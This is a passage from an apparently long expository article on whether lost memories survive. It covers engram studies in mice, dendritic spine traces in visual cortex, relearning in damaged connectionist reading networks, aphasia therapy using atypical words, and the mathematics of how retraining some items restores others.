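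This is better evidence of a surviving memory than freezing under the light, because the bursts contained no information about the cage or the shocks, yet the recovered fear was specific to the training cage. The same treatment also restored memories of a place to avoid and of where an object had stood. Stimulating the incoming fibres indiscriminately did not help. When the researchers killed the tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, freezing fell again.

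In 2017 the laboratory named this condition a "silent engram", which *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* defines as an engram that supports full recall under artificial stimulation but not in response to natural cues. MIT News reports that silent engrams lasted at least a week, and that a protein that stimulates synapse formation could make them respond to natural cues again. According to Medical Xpress's copy of that report (2017), mice treated this way two days after training later froze in the training cage as strongly as mice that had never been amnesic.

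### Whether freezing shows that the memory is intact

Freezing is a crude sign of memory. Training may have linked the tagged neurons to fear, so that activating them made the mice afraid without bringing back any memory of the cage. The day-2 test cannot rule this out.

Another of the 2015 experiments tested more directly what the tagged neurons represented. The researchers tagged neurons while mice explored cage A without shocks, then gave the mice anisomycin. Later they shocked the mice while using light to activate the tagged neurons. The mice then froze in cage A but not in cage B, as much as mice that had not received the drug, so the tagged neurons specifically represented cage A. Wiring that existed before the mice saw the cage could explain some of this, if it makes the same neurons respond to cage A every time. But the drug had reduced these neurons' response when the mice first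 returned to the cage, so learning must have contributed too.

In the same experiment, the mice feared a cage where nothing bad had happened to them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists the earlier work that used this method to create false memories. Because artificial stimulation can produce fear that corresponds to no real event, the fear alone cannot show that a memory is accurate.

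The tag also records which neurons were active during training, so the light can activate those neurons selectively, which the amnesic brain could not do unaided. As in Jang and colleagues' test on image classifiers, the experimenter supplies part of what the damaged system may have lost. But the tag cannot supply the link from those neurons to fear. The mice with CA1 silenced during training had the tags but showed no fear, so that link must have survived in some form in the amnesic mice.

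The memory may have survived in a weakened form. The light made the tagged neurons fire 20 times a second, which could be enough to activate even a weak trace. An outside researcher raised this possibility about the Alzheimer's mice in Zakaib's *Memory Retrieval, Not Storage, Hinders Mouse Models of Alzheimer’s*. *Encoding of contextual fear memory in hippocampal–amygdala circuit* found that in normal mice, fear learning strengthened the synapses from neurons that respond to the shock cage onto fear neurons in the amygdala, a region central to fear, but did not change synapses from randomly chosen neurons. After anisomycin, the strengthening was missing. At least part of the connection between the cage and fear had been lost, so the memory in these mice may be better described as "partly destroyed" than "blocked".

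*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* adds that light also changes the excitability of untagged neurons nearby, so activating the engram cannot explain all of the improvement. Even so, the tagged neurons were necessary in the Alzheimer's mice, since killing them undid the improvement.

The commentary *Rehebbilitating Memory* accepts that the memory survives but disputes why the mice cannot retrieve it. It proposes that a memory is still malleable just after training and becomes tied to the unusual internal state that the drug produces, so the animal cannot retrieve it without that state. In several experiments, animals recovered the memory when they were given the amnesia-causing drug again before the test. If missing spines were the whole cause, another dose should not have helped. This explanation is harder to apply to the Alzheimer's mice, which had no drug state to return to.

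### Which kinds of memory loss are failures of access

Some ordinary forgetting also seems to be reversible. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, mice remembered an object after a day but not after two weeks, and shining light on the tagged neurons brought the memory back. In *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025) rescued memories in another mouse model of Alzheimer's, using a drug-activated receptor instead of a light-sensitive protein. Memories may also be blocked in more than one way. *Progressive remote memory decline coincides with parvalbumin interneuron hyperexcitability and enhanced inhibition* links the loss of older memories in Alzheimer's mice to stronger inhibition of engram cells in the cortex.

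In the experiments of 2015 and 2016, activating engram cells produced recall only while the light was on. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports a longer effect. Mice that had lost sleep after meeting another mouse later failed to recognise it. Two days after light reactivated the tagged neurons, they seemed to recognise the other mouse without further stimulation, because they spent no more time exploring it than exploring a cagemate. This lack of a difference is weaker evidence than a measured difference would be, and the researchers say only that light alone "may be sufficient".

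In other amnesias, the memory itself seems to be lost. Fruit flies that learn to associate a smell with a shock form a fragile memory and a stable one at the same time, and a traumatic disturbance soon afterwards removes only the fragile one. Hiramatsu, Kabetani and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of a selective vesicle pool upon retrograde amnesia dissociates memory*, trace the loss to disruption of the one pool of vesicles that underlies the fragile memory. Vesicles are the packets of signalling chemical that a neuron releases at its synapses.

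Tomás Ryan, who worked on the 2015 experiments, thinks that many cases of amnesia after Alzheimer's disease, stroke and brain injury are also failures to access stored memories. Stroke is the hardest to explain this way because it kills neurons. In the experiment most like a stroke, killing the tagged neurons removed the recovered memory. The mice may also be a poor guide to Alzheimer's patients. A RIKEN researcher, commenting on Roy and colleagues on the website Alzforum, objects that these mice do not model early Alzheimer's disease, because neurons are already degenerating at that stage. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that storage may fail as the disease advances.

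### Spines that outlast an experience

Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct the wiring between CA3 and CA1 after learning. Engram cells, the neurons that had been active during learning, showed no strong preference for connecting to each other. Instead, the CA3 engram cells had expanded their connections in general, often through single terminals that reached several spines at once. Tonegawa's laboratory had found preferential connections between the dentate gyrus and CA3, and had tested them by stimulating neurons instead of tracing their shapes. Because the regions and methods differed, both results can be right, but the newer one makes it harder to treat preferential wiring as the general way the hippocampus stores memories.

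Researchers have watched individual connections in the visual cortex persist after the experience that produced them. Some neurons there respond to both eyes. If one eye stays closed for several days, they come to respond more to the open eye, and in adult mice this shift reverses within about a week of reopening. According to *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, an adult mouse typically needs at least five days of closure to show the shift, but a short closure is enough if the animal has been through one before. This faster second shift is a form of savings, which Ebbinghaus measured with lists of syllables.

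In 2009 Hofer, Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues, in *Experience leaves a lasting structural trace in cortical circuits*, looked for its cause. They fitted adult mice with a glass window over the visual cortex and photographed the same stretches of dendrite, the branches on which neurons receive signals, at least every four days. They followed 10,548 spines on 100 neurons. During eight days with one eye closed, the density of spines on neurons in layer 5 of the cortex rose from 399 to 434 per millimetre. Neurons that receive signals only from the closed eye showed no such change, so lack of input alone did not cause the increase.

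When the eye reopened, the neurons' responses returned to normal, but many of the new spines remained two weeks later. The second closure added no more spines than ordinary turnover would, yet three days of it shifted the responses more than the first three days of the original closure had.

The researchers also tested whether age, surgery or repeated imaging had stopped the mice from growing spines. They closed an eye for the first time in another group of mice that were the same age and had been imaged as many times. These mice, the equivalent of a never-trained control, grew new spines as expected, which shows that the earlier closure accounted for the difference between the groups.

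Changes in spine size may explain how the savings arose. Larger spines usually carry stronger synapses. The spines that appeared during the first closure shrank after the eye reopened and grew again during the second. New spines in mice that kept both eyes open showed no such pattern. Hofer and colleagues suggest that reopening the eye weakened the new synapses without removing them. The second closure would then have only had to strengthen existing connections, which is faster than building new ones.

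Hofer and colleagues did not test whether removing the extra spines would slow the second shift again, so the link remains a correlation. Neurons in the upper layers also shift towards the open eye, but their spines did not change significantly on the branches the researchers could see. *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex* (Zhou, Lai and Gan, 2017) reports that when one eye was closed in four-week-old mice, neurons lost more spines than usual, and that this loss persisted for at least the first few days after the eye reopened. In a young brain, the structural trace of an experience may therefore be missing connections instead of extra ones.

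## Damaged reading networks and patients who relearn words

Experimenters have more control over an artificial network than over a living brain. They can damage the network in a chosen place, retrain it, return it to its damaged state and retrain it another way. Since the 1980s, researchers have done this with small networks that read words, and have compared the networks with people who lost words after a stroke or head injury.

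### Twenty invented words

In *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986), Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words. It had 30 letter units, ten for each position in the word, and 30 meaning units, each standing for one feature of meaning. The letter units were connected to the meaning units only through 20 intermediate units, each of which was connected to every letter unit and every meaning unit. The words were random strings of letters, and each feature had a one-in-five chance of belonging to each word, so knowing 19 of the words gives no clue to the meaning of the twentieth.

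Units in a Boltzmann machine are either on or off. They switch at random, but a unit is more likely to be on when its total input is higher. To test the network, the researchers fixed a word's letter units and let the other units settle. To train it, they compared its activity when both the letters and the correct meaning were fixed with its activity when only the letters were fixed. The weight between two connected units went up if they were on together more often with the correct meaning fixed, and down if they were on together less often. After 5,000 sweeps, each a round of training on all 20 words, the network produced exactly the right set of features in 99.3 per cent of tests.

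Hinton and Sejnowski then added random noise to the weights of all the intermediate units' connections, and the score fell to 64.3 per cent. During the original training, 30 sweeps from that level of performance had added less than 10 percentage points. When they retrained the damaged network on the 20 words, it gained far more in the same number of sweeps.

Unlike a savings score, this comparison starts both networks at the same level of performance. The last third of the task was evidently not easy, since the network had learned it slowly the first time. Something in the damaged weights made them a better starting point than the weights of a half-trained network that performed just as well.

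Recovery was also fast after other kinds of damage. In some runs, the researchers set 20 or 50 per cent of the intermediate units' weights to zero and let those connections learn again. In another, they permanently removed five of the 20 intermediate units. The network could not return to its old weights because some were gone, so the remaining units had to do more of the work. Removing units resembles the effects of a stroke more closely than adding noise does.

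Removing a single intermediate unit caused errors in only about 1.4 per cent of tests, spread over several words, as expected from a distributed representation. In more than half of those errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word. The connections among the meaning units encoded which features go together, so when the network made an error, it often settled on another complete meaning.

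Retraining the noisy network on only 18 of the 20 pairs also improved its performance on the two held-out pairs. In 100 tests of those two pairs, correct answers rose from 30 to 90. In a second run with two different pairs held out, they rose from 17 to 98. Because the meanings are arbitrary, the network could not have inferred the held-out ones from the other 18 pairs, so they must have survived in the damaged weights. Practice recovered them because all the words share the same weights, and moving these back towards their old values for some words helps the rest.

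However, when Hinton and Sejnowski retrained the network on 15 pairs and held out five, the held-out pairs did not recover. The two successful runs, with two items each, show that this kind of recovery can happen in a small network, but they provide little evidence of how common it is or how much of the lost material an experimenter must retrain to bring back the rest.

### Damage near meaning and damage near spelling

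In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice built a larger reading network that could be compared with patients. It learned 40 real words of three or four letters, whose meanings were described by 68 features. Signals passed from letter units through intermediate units to meaning units, which produced a rough version of the meaning. A loop through "clean-up units" then adjusted this version until it exactly matched the meaning of a word.

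When the researchers damaged the network, it made mistakes like those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. When shown *cat*, it might produce the meaning of *cot*, which looks similar, or of *dog*, which means something similar. Damage almost anywhere in the network caused both kinds of mistake.

Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, retrained a version of this network after damaging it in one of two places. He removed either half of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units or 30 per cent of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units. He chose these amounts so that each lesion would leave about 20 per cent of the words correct. He then retrained the network on 20 of the words for 50 sweeps and tested it on all 40. The words that the damaged network still read correctly were split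 evenly between the practised and unpractised sets, so neither set began with an advantage. He repeated this with 20 different lesions of each kind, and for each lesion he also retrained the network from the same damaged weights on the other 20 words.

With damage near meaning, the network passed 90 per cent on the practised words in under 20 sweeps, and its score on the words it had not practised rose from 20 to 68 per cent. With damage near spelling, it needed more than 40 sweeps to pass 90 per cent on the practised words, and its score on the others fell slightly, though by no more than chance could explain.

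Plaut explains the difference by how structured the damaged connections' task is. A task is structured if similar inputs need similar outputs. A change that helps with one item then tends to help with others. Reading for meaning is not structured in this way as a whole, since *cat* looks like *cot* but means something quite different. But training divides the work into stages, some of which are structured. *Cat* and *dog* need much the same clean-up because their meanings share many features, so repairing the clean-up for one also helps the other. The connections from letters to intermediate units have to separate words that look alike and bring together words that look different, so relearning this for *cat* doesn't help with *dog*.

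If this is right, damage to a partly structured stage should produce an intermediate amount of spread. The connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units are such a stage, because by then the network has partly sorted the words by meaning. After damage there, unpractised words improved about a quarter as much as practised ones, compared with 61 per cent as much after damage near meaning.

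The location of the damage also determines which information survives. Damage to the clean-up loop left the route from letters to a rough meaning intact. The network still had the arbitrary part of its knowledge, which is which spelling goes with which meaning, so retraining only had to repair a stage that all the words share. Damage near the letters destroyed some of that arbitrary information. Practice on other words could not restore it, so the network had to relearn each affected word. The network's initial score was about the same in both cases, so a reading test immediately after the damage would not have distinguished them.

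Plaut returned to this topic in a longer 1996 paper with the same main title, where he also found that retraining was faster than the original learning.

### Patients whose unpractised words came back

The psychologists Max Coltheart and Sally Byng reported in 1989 on EE, a 40-year-old postal worker who had damaged the left side of his brain in a fall. About six months later, tests suggested that he had a specific difficulty getting from a written word to its meaning. Coltheart and Byng began his therapy with 24 words containing *-ough*, such as *through*, *cough* and *bough*. These letters have so many pronunciations that someone who does not recognise the word cannot reliably sound it out. EE studied 12 of the words on cards that combined each word with a picture of its meaning, such as a tree drawn on the word *bough*.

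Before therapy he read 4 of the 12 practised words correctly, and afterwards he read all 12, a gain of eight. On the 12 unpractised words he went from 1 correct to 7, a gain of six.

Since all these words share a spelling, EE might have learned something about *-ough* in general. The second study was less open to this problem. Coltheart and Byng asked him to read the 485 most common words in English, took the 54 that he misread, and divided them at random into two sets. His score rose from 44 to 100 per cent on the practised set and from 44 to 85 per cent on the unpractised set. Plaut reports that EE's reading was stable before the therapy and again after it, so spontaneous recovery probably does not explain the gains.

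The unpractised words were held-out items, so most of their improvement probably came from knowledge that had survived the fall. Therapy might also have made him more careful or more confident, and data from one patient are not enough to determine how much that contributed.

In other patients, the gains from practice spread less widely. CCM, whose writing was impaired, practised homophones, words such as *right* and *write* that sound the same but are spelled differently. In 1987 Marlene Behrmann reported that CCM's writing improved for 75 irregular words but not for unpractised homophones. Another patient, JB, practised reading homophones. He then read other homophones better too, but he still could not write even the ones he had practised reading.

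Plaut proposes that patients differ in this way because their damage lies at different stages. Damage near meaning should produce a lot of spread, and damage near spelling little or none. He adds that one could use the amount of spread to locate the damage. But testing the proposal requires some other evidence of where the damage is. Otherwise every patient fits, since anyone who improves on unpractised words would be said to have damage near meaning, and anyone who does not would be said to have damage near spelling. EE's initial tests narrowed the problem to the route from spelling to meaning but did not show where on that route it lay. CCM and JB are harder to use as evidence because some of their failures were in writing, which the network cannot do.

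### Retraining on atypical words

If practising some words can improve others, a therapist would want to know which words to practise. Plaut studied this question with a second network and 100 artificial words. He first generated a prototype, a random pattern of 50 features representing the centre of a category, as a sparrow-like bird might for birds. He then made each word by giving every feature of the prototype a chance of being redrawn at random, 10 per cent for typical words and 50 per cent for atypical ones. A redrawn feature often keeps its old value, so typical words differ from the prototype on fewer than two features on average, and atypical words on about eight.

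After training the network, he damaged the connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units, after which it got 35.6 per cent of the words right on average. He then retrained it on half of the typical words or half of the atypical ones. Practice on atypical words generalised more to the words left out of retraining, mostly because practice on typical words made the network worse at the remaining atypical ones.

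Plaut compares the words to scattered points. The average of the points at the edge lies close to the centre, so practice on a varied set of atypical words moves the weights in a direction that suits typical words too. The average of the central points, however, is far from the edge. For example, lessons on ostriches, penguins and swans cover beaks, eggs and feathers as well as running, swimming and long necks, while lessons on robins and similar songbirds keep covering the same few features.

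Kiran and Thompson (2003), in *The Role of Semantic Complexity in Treatment of Naming Deficits*, tested the prediction with four people who had fluent aphasia after a stroke. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with the fluent kind speak easily but often produce the wrong word, an invented word or no word. All four had great difficulty naming pictures. The study used 24 birds and 24 vegetables, and healthy adults had rated how typical each one was of its category. Each category had eight typical members, eight atypical ones and eight in between.

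Treatment sessions lasted two hours and took place twice a week. For each word in the set being trained, the patient tried to name the picture, sorted pictures into categories, picked out features that applied to the item, and answered questions such as whether it has wings. Training on a set continued until the patient named seven of the eight items correctly in two consecutive sessions, up to a maximum of 20 sessions. Every second session began with a naming test of the whole category.

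| Patient | Category | Set trained first | Spread to the rest of the category | Weeks of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birds | Typical | No | 25 |
| 1 | Vegetables | Atypical | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | Birds | Atypical | Yes | 11 |
| 2 | Vegetables | Atypical | Yes | 6 |
| 3 | Vegetables | Typical | No | 28 |
| 4 | Vegetables | Atypical | Yes | 6 |
| 4 | Birds | Atypical | Yes | 9 |

Patients who started with typical words took so long because they had to practise all three sets in turn. Patient 1 found this so frustrating that the researchers changed the plan and began her second category with the atypical words. While the patients worked on one category, their naming of the other did not improve, so neither general recovery nor growing confidence can explain the results. The strokes had also happened between nine months and eight years earlier, after most spontaneous recovery would have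 ended.

The names of the unpractised birds were also held-out items, since training on ostriches cannot teach anyone the word *robin*. When patients who had practised only atypical birds began to name robins, they must have still known the name after the stroke, and the training must have made it easier to retrieve. The patients saw pictures of the unpractised birds while sorting, but Patient 1 also saw such pictures when she was practising typical birds, and they did not help her name the birds she had not practised.

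Their mistakes changed in a way that fits this interpretation. Early on, patients often gave no answer, an invented word or just the name of the category. By the end they made far fewer mistakes, and more of those were close to the target in sound or meaning. None of Patient 1's mistakes on birds sounded like the right word before treatment, but 60 per cent did afterwards. Li, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of word production errors after typicality-based semantic naming treatment*, point out that most aphasia treatment studies score answers only as right or wrong, which hides changes of this kind. But the shift towards closer mistakes was the same whichever words a patient practised first, so it is evidence of better access to words in general and does not explain why the benefits of practising atypical words spread further.

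The patients' results also match the simulation less closely than it first appears. Practice on typical words harmed the network's performance on atypical ones, but in the patients it only failed to help. Their scores could hardly have fallen, though, as Patient 1 had named only three birds correctly in two baseline tests of 24. The tasks differ too, since Plaut's network goes from a written word to its meaning, while the patients had to name pictures aloud. Kiran and Thompson also taught features explicitly, which may have an effect that practising whole words does not.

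In theory, one could just as well make the opposite prediction. Typical members of a category have more of the features that its other members share, so lessons on typical birds might teach patients most of what they need for atypical ones. The direction depends on whether variety or shared features matter more for recovery, and calling atypical words more "complex" does not settle that.

### Later trials, including failures

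Kiran repeated the experiment with man-made categories. Eight of the nine patients in the two studies fitted the prediction, and the exception was a patient treated on clothing. In 2006 Stanczak, Waters and Caplan treated two more people. One of them, who had trouble with word meanings, practised atypical birds and got better at naming typical ones. Kiran's group acknowledged that the study as a whole showed that people with naming problems don't all respond the same way.

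A further small trial had worse results. Two patients, HS and BM, each practised eight typical members of one category and eight atypical members of another over the same period. HS learned the typical birds but made no progress on the atypical vegetables in 20 sessions, so there was no learning that could spread to typical vegetables. The failure to spread was clearer in BM, who learned to name seven of the eight atypical birds but did not improve on typical birds even after several weeks at that level.

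These two patients may have had a different kind of damage. Both recognised typical members of a category faster than atypical ones, as healthy people do. Kiran and Thompson describe earlier work in which people with Wernicke's aphasia, a fluent aphasia, did not show this difference. If training on atypical words works by rebuilding damaged knowledge of a category, it may do little for someone whose category knowledge is already normal. The explanation in the trial report was that BM had trouble choosing between competing words, a choice that is harder for typical items because they resemble one another so closely.

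The benefits of aphasia therapy rarely spread beyond what patients have practised. *Training flexible conceptual retrieval in stroke aphasia* notes that naming practice often helps only with the practised words. The patients in that study had trouble controlling which associations they retrieved. After training, they were better at finding associations they had practised repeatedly, but barely improved on new items in the same task. However, they did improve on a different test of associations that they hadn't practised, so the training had some wider effect that was hard to explain.

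A later trial of typicality treatment had a control group, which most earlier trials lacked. Patients who practised the features of atypical items became more likely over time to name unpractised typical items than unpractised atypical ones. On broader language tests, however, the patients who had responded to treatment improved more than the controls on only one task, which involved word meanings.

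The evidence therefore gives the prediction limited support. In several patients, practising atypical words clearly brought back others in the same category. But the treatment does not work for everyone, and nobody can reliably predict whom it will help. If Plaut's account is correct, this should depend on where the damage lies, but the trials have not sorted patients finely enough to test that.

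### Symptoms produced by relearning

Relearning can repair some of the damage, but in 2005 Stephen Welbourne and Matthew Lambon Ralph, at the University of Manchester, argued that it may also create some of the symptoms seen in patients. Most studies test patients only once their condition has stabilised, months after the injury. By then the brain may have spent a long time adjusting to the damage.

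They studied surface dyslexia, a disorder in which people read regular words well and can read invented words such as *beed*, but have trouble with irregular words, especially rare ones. People with the disorder often pronounce an irregular word as if it were regular, for example by reading *pint* to rhyme with *mint*. Earlier researchers had not convincingly reproduced this pattern by damaging networks that turn spelling into sound. Their damaged networks read everything too poorly and made too few of these regular-sounding mistakes.

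Welbourne and Lambon Ralph used a network of this kind, with 105 letter units, 100 intermediate units and 61 units for speech sounds. It learned almost 3,000 one-syllable words, and common words had more influence on its weights than rare ones. After 1,000 sweeps it read nearly all of them correctly, along with 97 per cent of regular invented words. The researchers then removed some of the intermediate units and carried on training with the full set of words, instead of treating the newly damaged network as a model of a patient.

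With 60 per cent of the intermediate units removed, the network got fewer than 10 per cent of words of each type right. Within 90 sweeps of retraining, it was back to 80 per cent on everything except rare irregular words. It got about 45 per cent of those right when the other types had largely recovered, and 88 per cent by sweep 600. With 75 per cent of the units removed, performance on common words returned almost to normal, but the network never got more than about half of the rare irregular words right. In some of the simulations, the share of mistakes that were regular-sounding pronunciations rose from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent during retraining.

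Relearning turned a small initial difference between word types into a large one. A damaged network has fewer units to share among its words. Learning a regular word such as *mint* also helps the network read *hint* and *tint*, and common words get more weight in training. Rare irregular words have neither advantage, so they recover last or not at all.

Slow, repeated damage produced an even wider gap between common and rare irregular words. The researchers removed 1 per cent of the connections from letters to intermediate units, retrained the network for 20 sweeps, and repeated this many times. When 70 per cent of the connections were gone, the network read 96 per cent of common irregular words correctly but only 25 per cent of rare ones. After a single lesion of that size followed by retraining, the figures were 100 and 45 per cent. This may help explain why most reported cases of surface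 dyslexia come from people who have semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, rather than from people who have had a stroke.

That disease also suggests another explanation, which Welbourne and Lambon Ralph accept for many patients. Reading irregular words may depend partly on knowing their meanings, so someone who is losing meanings would misread those words. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph claim only that relearning in a damaged route from spelling to sound could produce the same symptoms. They had little evidence from patients to test this, since few studies had followed reading in detail through the first months after an injury. If they are right, patients should at first read all kinds of words badly and only later show the selective difficulty with irregular words.

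In these simulations, a single network with no separate system for irregular words ended up with a highly selective deficit, and most of the selectivity appeared during recovery. This matters because when a patient has lost one ability and kept another, neuropsychologists often infer that the healthy brain has separate systems for the two. That inference assumes that the patient's mind is a normal mind with a part missing.

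Their last simulation came close to using a never-trained control. They removed intermediate units from some networks before any training, then trained them for 1,800 sweeps. They trained other networks for 1,000 sweeps, removed the same share of units, and trained them for 800 more. At every level of damage, the two groups finished with almost identical scores on every type of word. Final performance depended on how many units were left, and a network that had once read perfectly had no lasting advantage.

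The earlier learning may still have left a trace. The networks damaged after training had 800 sweeps to recover, while those damaged at the start had 1,800 sweeps to learn. The previously trained networks might have reached their final level much sooner, or both groups might have levelled off early. The comparison used final scores, but measuring how much relearning the earlier training had saved would require intermediate scores.

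## Why retraining on some items brings back others

The damaged reading networks relearned much faster than they had first learned, and practice on some words sometimes brought back others. Both effects also appear in networks with only two weights, where a reader can check every step by hand.

### The ravine

Hinton and Sejnowski explained fast relearning by comparing the network's error to a landscape. Every combination of weights is a place, the height of the ground is the error there, and training moves the weights downhill. In their account, the landscape contains a ravine with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently down to the solution. During the original training, the weights soon reach the floor and then move slowly along it, because a gentle slope produces only small changes. Damage pushes the weights up the sides. Relearning only has to bring them back down, which is quick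 because the sides are steep.

An invented network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how large the difference can be. Its error is 50*a*² + 0.5*b*², and each training step moves each weight downhill by 0.005 times the error's slope in that weight's direction. A half-trained network might be on the valley floor, at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, while a fully trained network that was then damaged might be on the valley's steep side, at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0. Both have an error of 0.5, so they would score the same on a test of performance. But the half-trained network needs 460 steps to reduce its error to 0.005, and the damaged one needs 4.

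The damage does not have to be entirely in the steep direction. If it moves both weights by 0.1, the steep direction still accounts for 99 per cent of the error. According to this explanation, the progress along the floor survives, and that was the part of the original learning that took longest.

### Two items that share two weights

The ravine explains why relearning is fast but not why unpractised words improve. Hinton and Plaut (1987) explained this improvement geometrically in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, and Stone and Jupp (2007) developed the explanation into a set of proofs in *Free-Lunch Learning*. Stone and Jupp use the term "free-lunch learning" for the effect in which relearning some forgotten items improves other, unpractised ones.

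The simplest example is a network with two input units and one output unit. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get the output. An item is a pair of inputs with a target output, and the error is the squared difference between the output and the target. Many combinations of the two weights give the right output for any one item. On a graph with one weight on each axis, these combinations form a straight line. A second item has its own line, and only the weights at the point where the lines cross give the right output for both.

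Suppose the lines cross at (0, 0), so both targets are zero. Item 1 has inputs (1, 0) and item 2 has inputs (0.5, 0.866). Damage then moves the weights to (0.8, 0.6).

- The output for item 1 is now 0.8 and its error is 0.8², or 0.64.
- The output for item 2 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 0.6, or about 0.92.
- Relearning item 2 changes each weight in proportion to that item's inputs, which takes the weights by the shortest route to item 2's line. They end up at about (0.34, −0.20).
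- The error on item 1 is now 0.34², or about 0.12, although the network has had no practice on it.

Damage in another direction can have the opposite result. If it moves the weights to (0.2, 0.98), item 1 starts with an error of 0.04. Relearning item 2 then moves the weights to about (−0.27, 0.16), and the error on item 1 rises to about 0.075. The error first falls to zero, about 42 per cent of the way through the correction, then rises as the output for item 1 overshoots its correct value of zero. The weights still finish much closer to the solution than they were after the damage, but more of the remaining distance lies in the direction that affects item 1.

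For these two items, after damage of a fixed size in a random direction, fully relearning item 2 improves item 1 in about 59 per cent of cases. On average, item 1's error falls by a quarter. At the start of relearning, item 1 improves in two-thirds of cases. Hinton and Plaut point out that the benefit weakens as retraining goes on. There is no benefit if the two sets of inputs are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each item then depends on a different weight.

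Hinton and Plaut saw a large benefit to unpractised items in a bigger network. It had 100 intermediate units and learned 100 random pairs of patterns, with ten zeros and ones in each pattern. They disrupted its memory by training it on five new pairs, then retrained it on some of the original 100. (Each connection also had a temporary weight that faded, but they say the explanation does not depend on this.) In the early sweeps of retraining, the unpractised pairs improved almost as much as the practised ones, even when they retrained the network on only 10 of the 100.

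In a network without intermediate units, trained on random patterns of zeros and ones, a small amount of practice on one item helps another item about a quarter as much, on average, as practising that other item would. If an item gets one unit of help from its own practice, then practising 50 items gives each unpractised item 50 × 0.25, or 12.5 units. Each practised item gets one unit from its own practice and 49 × 0.25 from the other items, or 13.25 units in total. The unpractised items therefore improve about 94 per cent as fast as the practised ones at first.

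### How much comes back without practice

Stone and Jupp calculated how much of the benefit is left when relearning is complete. Suppose that a network has *n* weights and has learned a set of unrelated items perfectly, with no more items than weights. After random damage, it relearns *n*₂ of them. This corrects the damage in *n*₂ independent directions, one for each practised item, and leaves it unchanged in the others. Random damage favours no direction, so on average those *n*₂ directions contain a share *n*₂/*n* of its squared size. The expected error on each held-out item falls by the same share:

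expected gain per held-out item = *n*₂/*n*

In this form the gain is between 0 and 1 because Stone and Jupp set the size of the damage to 1 and choose inputs that make the expected error after damage equal 1 too. The inputs in the two-weight example are shorter, so its errors and gains are smaller. But the result holds for inputs of any length if the gain is expressed as a share of the error.

They also proved that relearning some items is always more likely than not to improve performance on the held-out ones, and that improvement becomes almost certain as the network grows, if the numbers of practised and held-out items grow with it. In their simulations, relearning half of the items produced an average gain of about 0.5 on the held-out items, both in networks with 2 weights and in networks with 100. The gains clustered closely around 0.5 in the larger networks, but in the smaller ones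 the held-out item got worse in about a third of cases.

The formula also predicts that spare weights weaken the effect. Relearning 90 of 100 items removes 90 per cent of the error on held-out items in a network with 100 weights, but only 9 per cent in a network with 1,000. Stone and Jupp suggest that the brain's removal of inactive connections might help memory for this reason. In tests of unlearning, held-out items may fail to return in a network with many spare weights even though traces of them remain, because practice on the other items corrects little of the damage.

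The theory grew out of a 2001 experiment in which Stone, Hunkin and Hornby had volunteers learn the positions of the letters on a scrambled keyboard. After a period of forgetting, the volunteers relearned some of the positions, and their memory of the others improved too. Stone and Jupp's proofs also cover the experiment's control condition, which corresponds to learning new items instead of relearning old ones. The theory predicts less recovery in that case, which is what the experiment found.

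Other studies of people have not always found the effect, and Atkins (2001) did not. In a well-known opposite result, called part-set cueing inhibition, people who are shown some of the items they have learned recall fewer of the rest. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) note an exception that resembles the keyboard task. People who had learned a row of words recalled it better when they saw some of the words in their original positions than when those words appeared elsewhere. Hinton and Plaut had foreseen one reason why the benefit might be hard to detect in people, which is that practising some answers strengthens them, and they may then come to mind in place of the others.

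### Damage that is not random

In 2008 Stone and Jupp modelled damage by shrinking every weight towards zero by the same proportion instead of adding random noise. With only that assumption changed, their earlier result reversed, and relearning some items made the others worse on average.

The two items from the earlier example show why if we give them nonzero targets. Let the target be 1 for item 2 and either 1 or −1 for item 1. When both weights shrink to half their learned values, both outputs also halve, and the error on item 1 is 0.25 with either target. Relearning item 2 then raises the output for item 1 by 0.25. If item 1's target is 1, its output goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and the error falls to about 0.06. If its target is −1, its output goes from −0.5 to −0.25 and the error rises to about 0.56. Averaged over the two possible targets, the error on item 1 rises from 0.25 to about 0.31.

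After random damage, the errors on all the items come from the same shift in the weights, so correcting the error on one item tends to undo part of the error on another. Shrinking the weights instead leaves each output with an error that depends only on its own target. The correction for one item is then unrelated to the correction for another, and learning it interferes with the other item as any new learning would.

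Shrinking every weight to zero leaves these simple networks in the same state as if they had never been trained, so it serves as a never-trained control. Practice on some items does not help the others in this control, so the benefit after random damage comes from the original learning. The benefit also depends on the kind of damage. Deleting a random half of the connections, for example, is arithmetically the same as halving every weight and then, at random for each one, adding or subtracting the other half. This lesion combines shrinkage with random change, which have opposite effects on the held-out items.

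Stone and Jupp say nobody knows whether the brain forgets because its connections fade or because they drift at random. They suggest that evolution may have favoured drift because it makes relearning more productive, though drift also tends to enlarge the weights, which would make the brain use more energy.

Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained networks of the same size as Hinton and Plaut's on one task, degraded their performance, and then trained them on five new pairs unrelated to that task. They picture the fully trained weights at the centre of a sphere and the damaged weights on its surface. When there are many weights, the route from a random point on the surface to almost any target first passes through the inside of the sphere, which temporarily brings the weights closer to the centre.

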